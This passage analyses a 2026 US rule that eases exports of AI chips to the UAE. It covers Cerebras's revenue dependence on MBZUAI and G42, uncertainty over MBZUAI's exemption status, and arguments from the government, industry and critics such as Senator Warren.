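The July rule leaves the position of Cerebras's largest customer unclear. MBZUAI replaced G42 as the main source of revenue in 2025, according to figures from Cerebras:

| Year | Cerebras's revenue | Share from G42 | Share from MBZUAI |
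|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | not listed separately |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% |

MBZUAI is not on the approved list by name, so it can receive a CS-3 without a licence only if it is a government agency. The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.

The rule does not mention universities, and its only examples of agencies are the defence ministry and armed forces. A university founded and funded by the state could reasonably be considered part of the government, and it is not a corporation in the usual commercial sense. But a university that runs on public grants could also be a grantee, which would put it outside the exemption. An exporter would take a considerable risk by assuming that MBZUAI qualified.

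G42's approval does not automatically cover MBZUAI. Cerebras reports that accounting rules treat the two as related parties, but the approval covers only the companies listed. The rule extends approval to subsidiaries of the eight American companies but contains no similar provision for G42's affiliates.

G42 could buy the machines and let MBZUAI use them over a network. This might work if BIS regards the university as a customer for a computing service. If BIS regards it as an end user of the hardware, the exemption would not apply, because every end user must have approval. The safer options are for Cerebras to use the licences it already has for MBZUAI or for the university to request its own approval. The university could also continue to use machines in the United States.

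The uncertainty matters more to Cerebras than to Nvidia, which has many other large customers. MBZUAI also owed 77.9% of the money due to Cerebras from customers at the end of 2025. A licensing delay could therefore affect sales even while exports to G42 needed no licence. Cerebras expects OpenAI to provide a large share of its future revenue, which should gradually reduce its dependence on MBZUAI.

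### Arguments over the exports

The US government justifies the July rule mainly by its alliance with the UAE. In the Federal Register, BIS cites military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion, and the UAE's role as a trading hub. BIS also says that the UAE has an effective export control system and that BIS keeps an export control officer there. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to American strategy towards Iran and to potential revenue for technology companies.

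None of these reasons concerns the performance of a particular chip. The exemption would apply equally to one chip just above the thresholds and to a CS-4 with a combined TPP of more than a million. BIS has effectively decided to trust certain buyers with any amount of computing power, at least for now.

Cerebras has argued for more exports to the region. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Semafor in October 2025 that it was "very much in the US interest" to supply American computing infrastructure to the Gulf and to parts of Asia. He said practical measures could reduce the risk of chips reaching China. Cerebras also complained in its prospectus that licensing could favour competitors with more influence in government.

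Feldman's view has some technical support in the case of wafer-scale systems. A smuggler can remove GPUs from a server and resell them in small numbers, but a CS-3 is a large machine with a single processor and unusual power and cooling needs, and Cerebras describes its systems as difficult to repair in the field. A stolen one would be hard to keep running without the manufacturer's help. These obstacles protect only against physical diversion, however, and a Chinese company could still use a Cerebras system in Abu Dhabi over the internet.

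G42 presents itself as a safe owner of American technology. In 2024 Al Kaissi, who later became chief executive of Core42, told Semafor that the group wanted to be "a responsible custodian of this infrastructure". Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Al Kaissi argued the July rule would improve security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate.

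Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the rule the day BIS announced it. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and about possible risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The article also points to a sentence in which BIS promises to review applications involving MGX favourably. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family.

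The concern about MGX is serious because BIS gave specific reasons for favouring the UAE but none for singling out one firm. However, it does not show that the exemption for G42 is unsafe. The exemption's safety depends on whether G42 protects its hardware and screens its customers, and the public has little information about either. The security conditions in G42's 2025 approval and in Cerebras's licences are confidential.

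The July rule also weakens one of the government's oversight tools. When G42 needed a licence, BIS could examine a proposed shipment in advance and attach conditions to it. BIS expects the whole rule, including its provisions on military and other goods, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application could cover thousands of wafers.
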